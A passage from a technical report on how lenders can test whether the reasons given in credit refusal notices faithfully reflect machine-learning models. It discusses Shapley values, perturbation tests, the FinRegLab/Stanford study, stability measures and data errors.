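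The choice of donors can cause false alarms too. Revolving credit did not count against Sudjianto and Burakov's applicant in the comparison with randomly chosen near-passers, whose card use was similar. The best applicants probably use much less of their credit limits. If the lender swapped in their card records, the predicted risk would probably fall. Revolving credit would then look like a reason the notice had wrongly omitted, when the two calculations had used different comparison groups. Drawing the donors from the reference group removes this discrepancy.

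The test can also pass a reason that names the right factor but gets its direction wrong. For example, the woman who barely uses her cards received a notice listing "credit usage too high". Her donor will probably have moderate usage, which this model treats as safest, so her score improves, the usage reason falls in the ranking and the false reason passes. The test confirms that usage counted against her, but step 5 does not check whether it was too high or too low. Lenders can easily fix this by recording whether the donors' values were higher or lower than the applicant's. Here they would be higher, which contradicts the notice.

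### Measures for a whole explanation

The perturbation test checks one reason at a time. Other measures give a single number to a whole list of reasons or set of attributions. In the formulas below, *s* is the model's score, where a higher value means more predicted risk and favors refusal.

Shanklin and colleagues describe two measures that come from work on text models, where a tester deletes words from a passage and runs the model again. Let *R* be the set of features that the explanation picks out. *Comprehensiveness* is the fall in the score when the tester removes those features:

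$$\mathrm{COMP}(R)=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R})$$

*Sufficiency* is the fall in the score when the tester keeps those features and removes everything else:

$$\mathrm{SUFF}(R)=s(x)-s(x^{R})$$

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the score depended on the chosen features. Low sufficiency is also good, despite the confusing name, because sufficiency measures how far those features alone fall short of reproducing the score.

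A lender can't delete card use from an application the way it could delete a word from a text, so it has to substitute another value, such as the reference's. In the two-feature example, the applicant's log odds are −0.5. They fall to −2.5 with the reference's missed payments and to −2.0 with the reference's card use. A one-line notice that lists missed payments therefore has a comprehensiveness of 2.0 and a sufficiency of 1.5. One that lists card use has 1.5 and 2.0, which is worse on both measures. For a four-line notice, the lender would replace all four reasons together, which can reveal weaknesses that testing them one at a time misses. For example, each reason might matter, but the four together might explain only a third of the gap.

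Neither measure uses the sizes of the attributions. *Infidelity* does. The tester changes the input by an amount *I*, uses the attributions *φ* to predict how far the score will fall, and squares the error:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top}I-[\,s(x)-s(x-I)\,]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

A lower score is better. In this formula, *φ* is an amount per unit of change, so a tester using Shapley values first has to divide each one by the difference between the applicant's and the reference's values for that feature. The predicted fall is then the sum of the Shapley values of the features the tester replaced.

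In the two-feature example, the Shapley values give these predictions:

| Features replaced | Predicted fall | Actual fall | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card use | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Missed payments | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Both | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

If the three changes are equally likely, infidelity is about 0.17. No pair of attributions can bring it to zero, because the two separate falls add to 3.5 and the joint fall is 2.5. The lowest possible infidelity is 0.11, with attributions of about 1.17 and 1.67, which no longer add up to the gap they are supposed to explain. A moderate infidelity may therefore reflect interactions in the model, which no list of separate numbers can represent exactly.

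*Prediction gap on important features* (PGI) and *prediction gap on unimportant features* (PGU) usually involve small random changes instead of replacement. The tester takes the *k* features that the explanation ranks highest, adds noise to them and records how far the score moves in either direction. Then the tester does the same with all the other features:

$$\mathrm{PGI}=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\text{noise on top }k}\bigl|s(x)-s(x')\bigr|,\qquad \mathrm{PGU}=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\text{noise on the rest}}\bigl|s(x)-s(x')\bigr|$$

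A faithful explanation should have a high PGI and a low PGU, but both measures have drawbacks in lending. Small changes to an applicant's data may not move a tree model's score if they don't cross one of the model's cut-off points. Both measures also use the absolute change in score, which discards the direction of the effect. Suppose a long credit history strongly reduced an applicant's predicted risk. Adding noise to it will move the score a lot, so a list with credit history at the top can get a high PGI even though credit history would be a false reason for refusal.

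Shanklin and colleagues prove that each of three measures (infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency) can rank two explanations in the opposite order from one of the others.

### How much better than chance?

A comprehensiveness of 2.0 or an infidelity of 0.17 means little without a baseline, and a simple one is reasons picked at random. If replacing the listed reasons improves the score no more than replacing random ones, the applicant learns nothing from them.

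Random choice is a low bar, however. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, delinquency was the leading reason under the true risk formula for 56% of refused applicants, so a lender that put delinquency at the top of every notice would be right that often without looking at anyone's file. Picking at random among the six groups of features would be right for about 17%. The fitted model's 93% agreement with the true formula is therefore more informative when compared with 56% than with 17%.

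The largest public comparison of explanation tools for credit used both random features and a harder benchmark. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) reports the work, which was done by FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford's business school. The researchers started with files on 50 million Americans from one of the three national credit bureaus and selected people who applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. The models predicted serious delinquency, bankruptcy or a written-off card debt within 24 months of opening a card. The training and test sets together had about 650,000 records, and around 15% of the people with known outcomes defaulted.

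The team built four models. A logistic regression and a small neural network used 44 features. A larger neural network and a model built with XGBoost, a program for gradient-boosted trees, used all 652. The larger models were more accurate. XGBoost ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter 87% of the time, compared with 82% for the logistic regression.

Five of the seven technology companies in the project supplied reasons for this part of it, and the researchers added four open-source tools. Each of the nine tools had to name the four features that drove the refusal of each of 3,000 applicants, all with a predicted default risk above 10% under the XGBoost model. Six tools used SHAP, a software package that estimates Shapley values, and three used LIME.

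#### Fidelity

Blattner and colleagues used "fidelity" for roughly what this report calls faithfulness, and measured it in two ways. In the nearest-neighbour test, they looked for other applicants who closely matched the refused person on the four named features. If those features drove the refusal, the model should refuse most of the neighbours too. In the perturbation test, they shifted the value of each named feature by one standard deviation in the favourable direction, within the range seen in the data, and scored the applicant again.

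These are the average results for the two larger models:

| How the tool chose four features | Neighbours approved | Change in predicted default risk | Refused applicants who would now pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP values (4 tools) | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| LIME (3 tools) | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| At random | 33% | about 0 | 2% |

The model approved only 3% of the neighbours for the best tool and 42% for the worst, a higher rate than for features picked at random. In the perturbation test, the best tool's features lowered the predicted default risk by 5 points, while the worst tool's raised it by 2.

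The harder benchmark replaced each named feature with the one most closely correlated with it. The tools that used the largest positive SHAP values beat this benchmark every time, and the LIME tools beat it in 56% of comparisons. The harder benchmark matters because a model with 652 features has many near-duplicates, so a tool could easily beat random choice by naming a feature that is closely correlated with the right one.

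Part of LIME's poor result may come from how the tools ranked features, not from LIME itself. Two of the three LIME tools ranked features by absolute size, ignoring whether they raised or lowered the predicted risk. This kind of ranking can choose a feature that strongly helped the applicant. Two of the SHAP tools also ranked this way, and the model approved about 19% of their neighbours, against 4% for the tools that used only positive values. Blattner and colleagues did not report the LIME tools separately, so the size of the effect on LIME's result is unknown.

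LIME also did much better on the logistic regression. The features it chose lowered the predicted default risk by 12 points on average, compared with 7 for the tools that used positive SHAP values. LIME did worse on neighbours, with 18% approved against 9%. Its straight-line approximation suits a logistic regression, so testing a tool only on a simple model could give a lender false confidence in it.

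Even the best tools moved the larger models' scores only a little, and at least 85% of refused applicants stayed refused. Blattner and colleagues give several explanations: each of the hundreds of features has a small weight, the changes had to stay within the range of the data, and some applicants were far from approval. Changing a feature without its near-duplicates also understates its effect. The nearest-neighbour test is less prone to this problem, because people who match on four features tend to resemble each other on related ones.

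#### Consistency and usability

To measure consistency, the researchers counted how many of the four features two tools shared for the same applicant and model. On the larger models, two tools that both used positive SHAP values shared only 1.8 on average, and two LIME tools shared 0.3. When the researchers sorted the features into 14 broader types, such as loan balance or severe delinquency, the average for the positive SHAP tools rose to 2.25.

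So two faithful tools can give the same person noticeably different lists of reasons. Much of the disagreement was between closely related features, such as two measures of the same balance. Features that two positive SHAP tools ranked in the same position had an average correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.17 for random pairs. Grouping features increases agreement, but part of the increase can be automatic. With four categories based on loan type, the positive SHAP tools shared 3.1 out of 4, but any two lists would overlap heavily with so few categories.

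To test usability, the companies had to propose changes that would get each refused applicant approved within 12 months. Proposals for the logistic regression averaged eight changes and would have worked for 80% of applicants, while those for XGBoost averaged 62 changes and would have worked for 36%. The most successful XGBoost proposals would have worked for 98% of applicants, but they averaged 235 changes per person, and 28% of those changes were larger than any seen in the data over a year, which makes such advice useless to an applicant. For about a third of applicants, a company's proposed changes had no features in common with its own list of reasons for the refusal, so a faithful reason is often a poor guide to what someone should do next.

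FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a summary for policymakers, concluded that some tools were reliable but that none was best for every regulatory task. The credit bureau required the researchers to hide some feature names, so the companies could not turn features into the reasons that people read on a notice. The study did not test grouping or wording, which is a large gap because several of the errors described earlier arise in those steps.

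#### What the 2026 framework changed

FinRegLab based its 2026 test on the 2023 one and filled part of that gap. The new test examines each stated reason, with all of its features, instead of a single feature. It takes replacement values from a real person, whereas the 2023 test shifted each number by one standard deviation. The main version of the 2023 test also flipped every yes/no feature and chose new categories at random, even when that might raise the predicted risk. The new test checks both that the score improves and that the reason falls in the ranking.

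The new test should produce larger improvements because it replaces a whole group of weak values with those of an excellent applicant, so its figures are hard to compare with those from 2023. If a lender found that these changes improved 40% of its refused applicants enough for approval, that would not show that its tool was better than the ones in the table, which reached 13% with much smaller changes.

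The new procedure omits some useful parts of the older study. It compares listed reasons with lower-ranked ones, but not with random or closely correlated features, and it drops the nearest-neighbour test. A lender could add all three checks with little extra work, since it already has the sample and the model. Comparing against correlated features would be especially useful for checking the groupings. If replacing a feature outside the group improves the score as much as replacing the whole group, the lender may have grouped the features wrongly.

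### Do the reasons stay the same?

Two applicants with nearly identical files and scores should normally get the same reasons. FinRegLab reports that some lenders check their refusals for this. A simple measure is the share of reasons that two notices have in common:

$$\text{overlap}(x,x')=\frac{|R(x)\cap R(x')|}{n}$$

*R*(*x*) is the set of reasons on applicant *x*'s notice, and *n* is the number of reasons on each notice. A lender would average this over many pairs of similar applicants whose scores are also close. If the scores didn't have to be close, the check would penalise accurate explanations. A tree model may treat 59% and 61% card use very differently, and if two otherwise identical applicants fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, their notices should differ.

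A lender that sent every applicant the same four reasons would get a perfect stability score of 1, whether or not those reasons reflected the model's decisions. The stability measure is therefore useful only alongside a test of faithfulness.

Near-ties are a common source of instability. In FinRegLab's example, unsecured balances and bankruptcy tie, so if the lender could list only three reasons, a few dollars of debt could decide which of the two appeared. Reasons can also change when a lender compares each applicant with 50 people drawn at random from a larger group, because a second draw may give slightly different attributions. The lender can measure this variation by calculating the same applicant's attributions twice, and can remove it by using the same 50 people for everyone or by drawing many more.

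Reasons can also change when a lender retrains its model, even on the same data. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 XGBoost models on 2005 records of 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan. The models differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. They were almost equally accurate, each with a 77.4% to 78.1% chance of ranking a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter.

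For each model, Lin and Wang ranked the 79 features by their total absolute SHAP values over all accounts. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's *W*:

$$W=\frac{12\sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i-\bar R)^2}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

Here *m* is the number of models, *n* is the number of features, *R*<sub>i</sub> is the sum of feature *i*'s ranks across the models, and *R̄* is the average of those sums. *W* is 1 when all the models give the same ranking and 0 when there is no agreement. Lin and Wang found that the consistency of a feature's rank depended on the feature's importance, so a single figure for all features can be misleading.

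*W* can be even more misleading for notices. Suppose two models rank 79 features identically, except that the features in places one to four in the first model are in places five to eight in the second, and vice versa. *W* would still be above 0.999. If an applicant's own ranking changed in that way, all four reasons on a notice listing the top four features would change. Rankings over all accounts also don't show what happens to any one person. A lender that wants to know whether retraining affects its notices should generate them for the same refused applicants under both models, and count how many have a different leading reason or a different set of reasons.

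## Why faithfulness tests disagree and what they cannot show

A lender that applies several of these measures to the same reasons can get contradictory results without making a mistake. Shanklin and colleagues published a proof of this for infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency in November 2026, using a small invented model with four yes/no features. The model gives a score of 20 when all four features are present, and removing them one at a time lowers that score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three competing explanations each give every feature an attribution, and the two features with the largest attributions become the stated reasons.

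| Attributions for features 1 to 4 | Stated reasons | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is the best of the three on one measure. The top one matches the four single removals exactly, so its infidelity is zero. But it has the worst sufficiency, because feature 1 has most of its effect in combination with features 3 and 4. Adding feature 1 to those two raises the score from 6 to 17, while features 1 and 2 alone produce a score of only 1.

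Adding a feature never lowers the model's score, so the model isn't erratic. Still, a constructed case shows only that such reversals can happen, not how often they happen with real credit files.

### Three choices in every test

Shanklin and colleagues trace the conflict to three choices that every test designer must make: which altered records to compare with the applicant's, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results into one number. Comprehensiveness and infidelity make all three choices differently.

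| Choice | Comprehensiveness | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | One record, with all the listed features replaced | Many records, changed by amounts drawn from a chosen distribution |
| Good response | The score falls a long way | The score changes by the amount the attributions predict |
| Combination | None needed, as there is only one comparison | Average of the squared errors |

They fit six other measures into the same scheme. FinRegLab's perturbation test fits only partly, because it also checks that the tested reason drops in the ranking. That check requires new attributions for the edited record, whereas the scheme uses only the model's scores for the two records.

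Comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure different quantities, so they can disagree and both be right. According to Shanklin and colleagues, they conflict because a faithful explanation must be accurate, but a bare list of features doesn't specify what the explanation claims. "Delinquency and card use" could mean that the refusal depended on those two factors, which comprehensiveness tests. It could also mean that those two factors alone would have been enough for a refusal, which is closer to what sufficiency tests.

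More precise measurement won't settle which meaning of faithfulness is right. The lender has to decide what its notice should tell people, then choose a test to match. Because the choice is its own, it could try several measures and report the most flattering one. Choosing the measure and writing down why before it sees any results would largely prevent this.

### The test hidden in a bank's method

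Shanklin and colleagues apply their scheme to a method that Nair and colleagues proposed at Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for it. The method lists the *k* factors (groups of features) with the largest Shapley values. Nair and colleagues presented it as a way to choose reasons, but it also implies a test for ranking every possible notice that lists *k* factors.

To run this test, the lender replaces a group *D* of factors with the reference's values. It records how far the log odds fall and what share of the notice's reasons were in the group. It repeats this for every group except the empty one and the full set, and calculates a weighted correlation between the two numbers:

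$$\operatorname{Corr}_{D}\left(s(x)-s(x^{\setminus D}),\ \frac{|N\cap D|}{k}\right),\qquad \text{weight of }D\ \propto\ \frac{1}{\binom{m}{|D|}\,|D|\,(m-|D|)}$$

*N* is the set of reasons on the notice and *m* is the total number of factors. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this correlation ranks notices in the same order as their average Shapley value. The bank's method therefore always picks the notice that scores highest on this test, so a lender would learn nothing by using the test to validate the method. The exercise is useful because it shows that the choice of reference and the treatment of joint effects both need a justification from outside the mathematics.

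#### Why the reference should be near the approval line

Shanklin and colleagues give three arguments for a reference close to the approval line. A notice explains why the lender refused someone instead of approving them, so the comparison should involve the standard for approval. One of the two sample methods in the official comments uses applicants at or just above the passing score. And if applicants are meant to learn from the notice, it should show where they fell short of qualifying, not where they differ from an excellent borrower.

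The illustration by Nair and colleagues shows how much this can matter. Their reference profile takes the 75th percentile of each feature (with credit age reversed, so that a higher value means more risk) and has a predicted default probability of 1.6%. The lender refuses anyone above 25%, and one applicant is at 29.4%. In log odds, the applicant is at −0.88, the approval line at −1.10 and the reference at −4.12. The attributions therefore explain a gap of 3.24, although a fall of 0.22 would have secured approval. About 93% of the gap lies between the approval line and the reference. Credit age alone has an attribution of 1.93, almost nine times the fall the applicant needed.

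The legal argument is weaker than the other two, because the second sample method compares the applicant with everyone who applied. "Near the line" also doesn't specify which near-passers to use. Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference near the line in the direction of the refused applicant, which seems to mean near-passers who resemble that applicant. Sudjianto and Burakov found that swapping random near-passers for similar ones often changed the leading reason, and they note that Shapley's rule supports neither choice.

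Their simulation also shows a drawback of comparing refused applicants with similar near-passers. The most common switch, for 11% of refused applicants, was from delinquency to revolving credit. Those applicants had an average of 1.22 accounts at least 30 days overdue, compared with 1.02 for the similar near-passers and 0.61 for the random ones. Delinquency became a weaker reason largely because the similar near-passers were behind on their payments too. These applicants might still reasonably want to know about the delinquency.

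Even who belongs to the near-passing group depends on the model. When Sudjianto and Burakov refitted their model with CatBoost, another program for boosted trees, and kept the approval rate the same, only 78% to 82% of the original near-passers still passed.

#### One joint effect, several defensible notices

How to treat joint effects is harder to settle. Shanklin and colleagues invent an applicant with a short history, high card use, delinquency and inquiries. The short history and high card use add 4 to the log odds only when they occur together, so each is credited with 2. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5. Scoring three possible two-reason notices in different ways shows how much the result depends on the choice of test.

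| Reasons on the notice | Total Shapley value | Fall from correcting each alone | Fall from correcting both | Shortfall if only these remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, inquiries | 5.5 | 3 and 2.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Card use, delinquency | 5 | 4 and 3 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Short history, card use | 4 | 4 and 4 | 4 | 5.5 |

Shapley values and sufficiency (the last column, where low is good) favour delinquency and inquiries. Comprehensiveness favours card use and delinquency. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone favours short history and card use, even though correcting both achieves no more than correcting one. The test implicit in the bank's method gives the three notices correlations of 0.69, 0.60 and 0.43.

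The argument for Shapley values is that they count the joint effect of 4 once, rather than crediting it in full to both history and card use. This makes sense if a principal reason is one that accounts for a large share of the gap. But the official comments don't define a principal reason that way or require lenders to state shares. If the notice is meant to help people find errors, there is a strong case for listing card use.

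Ranking reasons by single corrections instead would break down if the penalty of 4 applied when *either* problem was present.

| | Penalty needs both problems | Either problem is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of card use | 2 | 2 |
| Fall from correcting card use alone | 4 | 0 |
| Fall from correcting card use and history | 4 | 4 |

The Shapley values are identical in the two cases, but correcting card use removes the whole penalty in one and has no effect in the other. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a rule to replace Shapley values, and the table suggests that no ranking based on one number per factor would work in both cases.

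A lender can at least tell which case it has by correcting the factors separately and then together. If correcting card use alone would remove 4, the lender could mention this in addition to the principal reasons. It should also record why it left card use off the list, because a regulator could argue that the factor with the largest single effect was a principal reason, which the lender is not allowed to omit.

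### What an applicant can infer from a correct explanation

Suppose the lender settles all of this and sends exact attributions. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) examines what the recipient could then conclude about the model. "Local" means that the explanation concerns one person's result, and "post-hoc" means that it is computed after the model has produced that result.

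Their definition starts with all the models that the recipient thinks the lender might be using, such as every possible decision tree. Her own score rules out the trees that would have scored her differently. The explanation then rules out the trees that would have come with a different explanation. It is *informative* if this second step also narrows the ways in which the remaining models could score other people. In symbols,

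$$\Pr_{S}\bigl(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr)>0$$

*S* is a random sample of other applicants. *F*<sub>predict</sub> contains the models that match the recipient's score, and *F*<sub>explain</sub> contains those that also match her explanation. The bar with *S* means the sets of scores that these models could give to the sample. The formula requires some chance that the explanation rules out a set of scores that was possible before it. Many common explanations fail even this weak requirement, which an explanation can meet by restricting the model only in a tiny region around her own record.

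| Explanation | Uninformative when the model could be | Informative when |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the score at the applicant's record | Any smooth function, even one with a limit on its steepness | The slope can change only at a limited rate |
| Shapley values | A tree of any depth, or a sum of such trees with one per feature | The model is a tree of limited depth |
| A rule that holds for most, but not all, similar records | A tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited, or the rule has no exceptions |
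| Some other record that would get the opposite decision | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree's depth is limited, or the score can change only at a limited rate and the lender also reports the other record's score |
| The nearest record that would get the opposite decision | None of these | Always, for these kinds of model |

The proof for Shapley values relies on the fact that a person's Shapley values depend only on the model's average score and on its scores for records that share at least one exact value with hers, such as the hybrid records in the calculation. A deep enough tree can put each of the other applicants in the sample into a tiny compartment that contains no such record. Someone could then change all of those applicants' scores and, with small adjustments elsewhere, leave her Shapley values unchanged.

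A tree with at most *K* levels of questions has at most 2<sup>*K*</sup> compartments, so it can fit only a limited number of such changes. Four levels allow up to 16 compartments, and 50 allow more than a thousand trillion. With 50 levels, the explanation still counts as informative, though it might tell the applicant almost nothing. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their definition establishes whether an explanation gives any information, not how much. This matters in credit because a boosted model can add up hundreds of shallow trees, and the total can vary about as finely as the output of a single very deep tree.

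The most surprising failure involves models that add up a separate curve for each feature. These models have no joint effects, and Shapley values recover each feature's contribution exactly. But if the curves can be arbitrarily jagged, you can't infer anything about the contribution at 52% card use from the contribution at 53%.

The result for opposite decisions affects the Court of Justice's suggestion that companies tell people how far different data would have changed the outcome. If a phone company tells someone that €200 more in monthly income would have got her the contract, she knows the outcome only for that one record, and €210 more might not work. If the company could prove that this was the *nearest* record with a different result, she would know that every smaller change also leads to refusal. But the programs that find such records usually search by rules of thumb, so the record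 they find may not be the nearest.

Collecting more explanations doesn't solve the problem. Günther and colleagues prove that explanations that fail for one person also fail for any finite number of people (for the rules in the table, provided they don't overlap). But their results concern what a recipient can rule out with certainty. Someone who guesses that paying down a credit card will help may well be right most of the time, because real credit models are rarely as jagged as the ones in the proofs.

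The theorems limit what people outside the lender can safely conclude from a correct list of reasons. They don't undermine perturbation tests, because the lender has the model and can score any record. Günther and colleagues suggest adding information about how simple or stable the model is. For example, a lender could check that every card-use figure below 40% would have led to approval with the rest of the file unchanged, and then tell the applicant.

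### Readable models or tested explanations

These results bear on an older dispute about whether organisations should use complex models for such decisions. Günther and colleagues recount that in 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called for an end to post-hoc explanations, which she described as "misleading and often wrong". Her side wants models simple enough for people to read, while the other side accepts complex models as long as someone tests the explanations. In credit, much of the evidence comes from companies that sell one kind of model or another.

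Zest AI's *Model Explainability* (2025) argues for complex models, which the company sells to lenders. It points out that even simple models may have a few dozen features, some of them ratios, and that nobody works out their reasons by hand. A large weight also means little until an analyst knows how much the feature varies between applicants. These are good reasons to doubt that readable models make explanation trivial. Even with a plain table of points, someone has to choose a comparison group, but a purely additive model does remove the problem of dividing joint effects between features.

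Zest AI also argues that simpler models are less accurate, so lenders who use them make more bad loans or turn away more good borrowers. It claims that switching to machine learning has in many cases raised approvals of Black and Hispanic borrowers by 40% without increasing defaults, but it gives no data for this figure.

Zest AI's evidence on explanations is more detailed. It ran a perturbation test much like FinRegLab's on one of its models, using values from approved borrowers. Average score improvements ranged from 15% for overdue collection accounts to 53% for credit limits, and the tested reasons fell by 5 to 16 places in the ranking. These results are in the expected direction, but the company doesn't report results for unlisted or random reasons, so its figures can't show that the listed reasons were the principal ones.

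Zest AI rejects explaining a model by removing one feature at a time, because this can't account for interactions between features. Yet its own validation test replaces one reason at a time, so it has the same weakness whenever two reasons interact.

NeuroDecision, sold by the US credit bureau Equifax, falls between the two sides. Its models are neural networks with dozens of inputs, so they are hardly readable, but each feature can push the score in only one direction. In *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*, McBurnett, Turner and colleagues compared one with an unconstrained XGBoost model on 45,000 customers of a European lender. The Gini coefficient, which measures how well a model separates defaulters from others and is 1 for a perfect model, was 0.421 for NeuroDecision with 30 features and 0.424 for XGBoost with 80. For one customer, the XGBoost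 model counted high loan payments relative to income in the customer's favour.

The Equifax team calls explanations like this nonsensical, but this one may have been faithful to a strange model, in which case the problem is the model. In another comparison, 99.79% of the reasons from an unconstrained network differed from the constrained network's in order or content. This figure doesn't show how many reasons were wrong, because it treats the constrained model as correct and counts even a change of order as a difference. Both companies do reject stand-in models. When McBurnett and colleagues used a logistic regression to explain a neural network, the reasons didn't match for 95% of consumers.

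It is still unclear how much accuracy lenders would lose by using simpler models. In the simulation by Nair and colleagues, a constrained network ranked a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter 79.7% of the time on new data, compared with 78.7% for an unconstrained one. The constraints came from experts' knowledge of credit and the simulated data imitated real behaviour, so the constraints probably fitted unusually well. The large study by FinRegLab and Stanford researchers doesn't settle the question either, because its more accurate XGBoost model also had many more features than its logistic regression. A fairer comparison would give readable, constrained and unconstrained models the same features and test them on later applicants, ideally with someone who has no commercial interest in the result running it.

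The theorems don't settle the dispute for either side. They support limits on depth and on how fast a score can change, but a model can meet those limits and still be far too large to read. A model with one jagged curve per feature would be easy to print on a page, but its Shapley values would be uninformative to anyone who hadn't seen the page. Readability therefore mainly helps people who can see the model, such as the lender's staff and its regulators. Refused applicants normally receive only a few lines of reasons, however simple the model is.

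## Checking reasons against the data

The tests so far compare explanations with the model's own scores, so a reason can pass them and still mislead the applicant. They can't detect a wrong figure in someone's credit file, a feature that stands in for another, or a chance pattern the model learned from its training sample. The lender also has to examine the data to find these problems.

### Wrong inputs

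If a credit file contains someone else's missed payments, a notice that lists late payments will pass a perturbation test, because the model used them. The applicant's chance of spotting the mistake depends partly on the notice's wording. FinRegLab points out that "90-day delinquencies on mortgage loans" may be easier to check than a broader phrase about delinquencies. But the specific wording may lead some people to pay their mortgage and neglect other debts, although a serious delinquency on those would probably hurt their scores about as much.

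Lenders can find errors that affect many files at once, often with simple counts. In the Taiwanese credit card data that Lin and Wang used for their 100 models, none of the 30,000 accounts is recorded as one month behind on payments in April 2005, but 2,766 are recorded as two months behind. An account normally has to be one month late before it is two months late, so the codes are probably mislabeled. Lin and Wang don't discuss this, yet a two-month delay in September was the first or second most important feature in 97 of their models. If the September codes have the same fault, a lender using such a model could accurately report what the model scored and still list delays that never happened.

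Codes for missing information cause similar trouble. Sudjianto and Burakov also applied their method to real data on home-equity credit lines, where −7 and −8 mark special cases. They let the trees treat these codes as ordinary numbers and didn't test other ways of handling them. If −7 in a field for months since the last late payment meant "never late", a tree that split the field at six months would group people who had never paid late with people who had just missed a payment.

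### True to the model or true to the data

People who use much of their credit limit also tend to apply for more credit, so many inquiries on a file suggest high card use even without the balances. The two versions of the Shapley value mentioned earlier can disagree because of this correlation. One fills in switched-off features with values from the whole reference group, regardless of the applicant's other features, while the other uses values only from people who resemble the applicant on the features that are switched on. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, call the results interventional and observational Shapley values, respectively.

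An invented model shows the difference. Its log odds of default rise by 1 for every standard deviation of card use above the average, and inquiries have no effect. Both features are normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.6. The applicant is two standard deviations above average on both, and the reference is the average applicant.

| Features switched on | Rise in log odds with independent filling | Rise in log odds with conditional filling |
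|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Card use | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Inquiries | 0 | 1.2 |
| Both | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The 1.2 appears because people with this many inquiries have card use 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 standard deviations above average. With conditional filling, inquiries add 1.2 if they come first, and card use adds the remaining 0.8. If card use comes first, it adds all 2.0. Averaging the two orders gives card use 1.4 and inquiries 0.6. With independent filling, card use gets 2.0 and inquiries get 0.

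More generally, let *β* be the model's weight on card use, *ρ* the correlation, and *u* and *q* the applicant's card use and inquiries in standard deviations above average. Independent filling gives *βu* and 0, while conditional filling gives

$$\phi_{\text{use}}=\beta\Bigl(u-\frac{\rho q}{2}\Bigr),\qquad \phi_{\text{inquiries}}=\frac{\beta\rho q}{2}$$

For an applicant with *u* = 0.5 and *q* = 2.5, conditional filling gives card use an attribution of −0.25 and inquiries 0.75. Card use would count in her favour, even though it was the only thing that raised her score, and her notice would list inquiries, which the model never used.

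Conditional filling can also reverse a reason about a feature that the model does use. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) describes a loan applicant who has one more credit line than the average applicant but one fewer than similar applicants.

Independent filling therefore suits an adverse action notice, which is allowed to list only scored factors. Chen and colleagues also prefer it for loans. They trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, and ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of Shapley value. When they reset up to ten features to the average, one after another, the predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the independent ranking. This result was close to guaranteed, though, because resetting a feature to its average in a linear model removes exactly its independent Shapley value.

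Conditional filling is more useful for studying the world than for explaining one model. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional values identified more of those genes, even though the model had kept only some genes from each correlated group. In a model of five-year mortality, conditional filling gave importance to body mass index, which the model did not use, because it was correlated with features the model did use. A lender could look for hidden discrimination by running the same calculation with a protected characteristic in place of body mass index, although Chen and colleagues note that simpler correlation checks can also find features that stand in for such a characteristic.

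A feature's share of the score can also differ from the evidence it gives about default. Sudjianto and Burakov measure that evidence by comparing the odds of default with and without the feature, given everything else in the file. If people with otherwise identical files default 10% of the time, and an applicant's card record raises this to 20%, the odds rise by a factor of 2.25. The evidence is the natural logarithm of that factor, 0.81. Among refused applicants in their simulation, revolving credit contributed 0.42 to the average score gap but added only 0.19 of evidence once the rest of the file was known. Late payments and inquiries already showed much of the same financial stress. The two figures use different comparison groups, so they need not match even for a perfect model. A notice has to follow the score, but an applicant could easily infer too much from it about her own chance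 of default.

### Applicants who could not exist

Independent filling combines values that never occur together. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) gives the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. A credit model will score such a record even though its training data had no similar cases, so the attributions depend partly on how the model happens to behave on such records.

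Shuffling a feature's values between records, a common way to measure its importance, can give misleading results even when the true formula is simple. *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation* (2019) tested this on simulated data with ten features, two of them correlated, and a linear formula for the outcome. The results were misleading when the model was flexible and the features were correlated, and both conditions are common in credit. If two features almost always move together, a tree model can split on either one, and its scores for records where they diverge are largely accidental.

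Sudjianto and Burakov knew the true risk of every record in their simulation, so their results give some idea of how much this matters for stated reasons. On hybrids of refused applicants and near-passers, the model's typical error was 0.24 to 0.27 in log odds, about the same as the 0.23 to 0.30 for real refused applicants. For one hybrid in twenty, the error exceeded about 0.5, a third of the average score gap. These figures are fairly reassuring, but the simulation had only six groups of features and always switched linked fields together. A lender that switches hundreds of overlapping features one at a time could see much larger errors.

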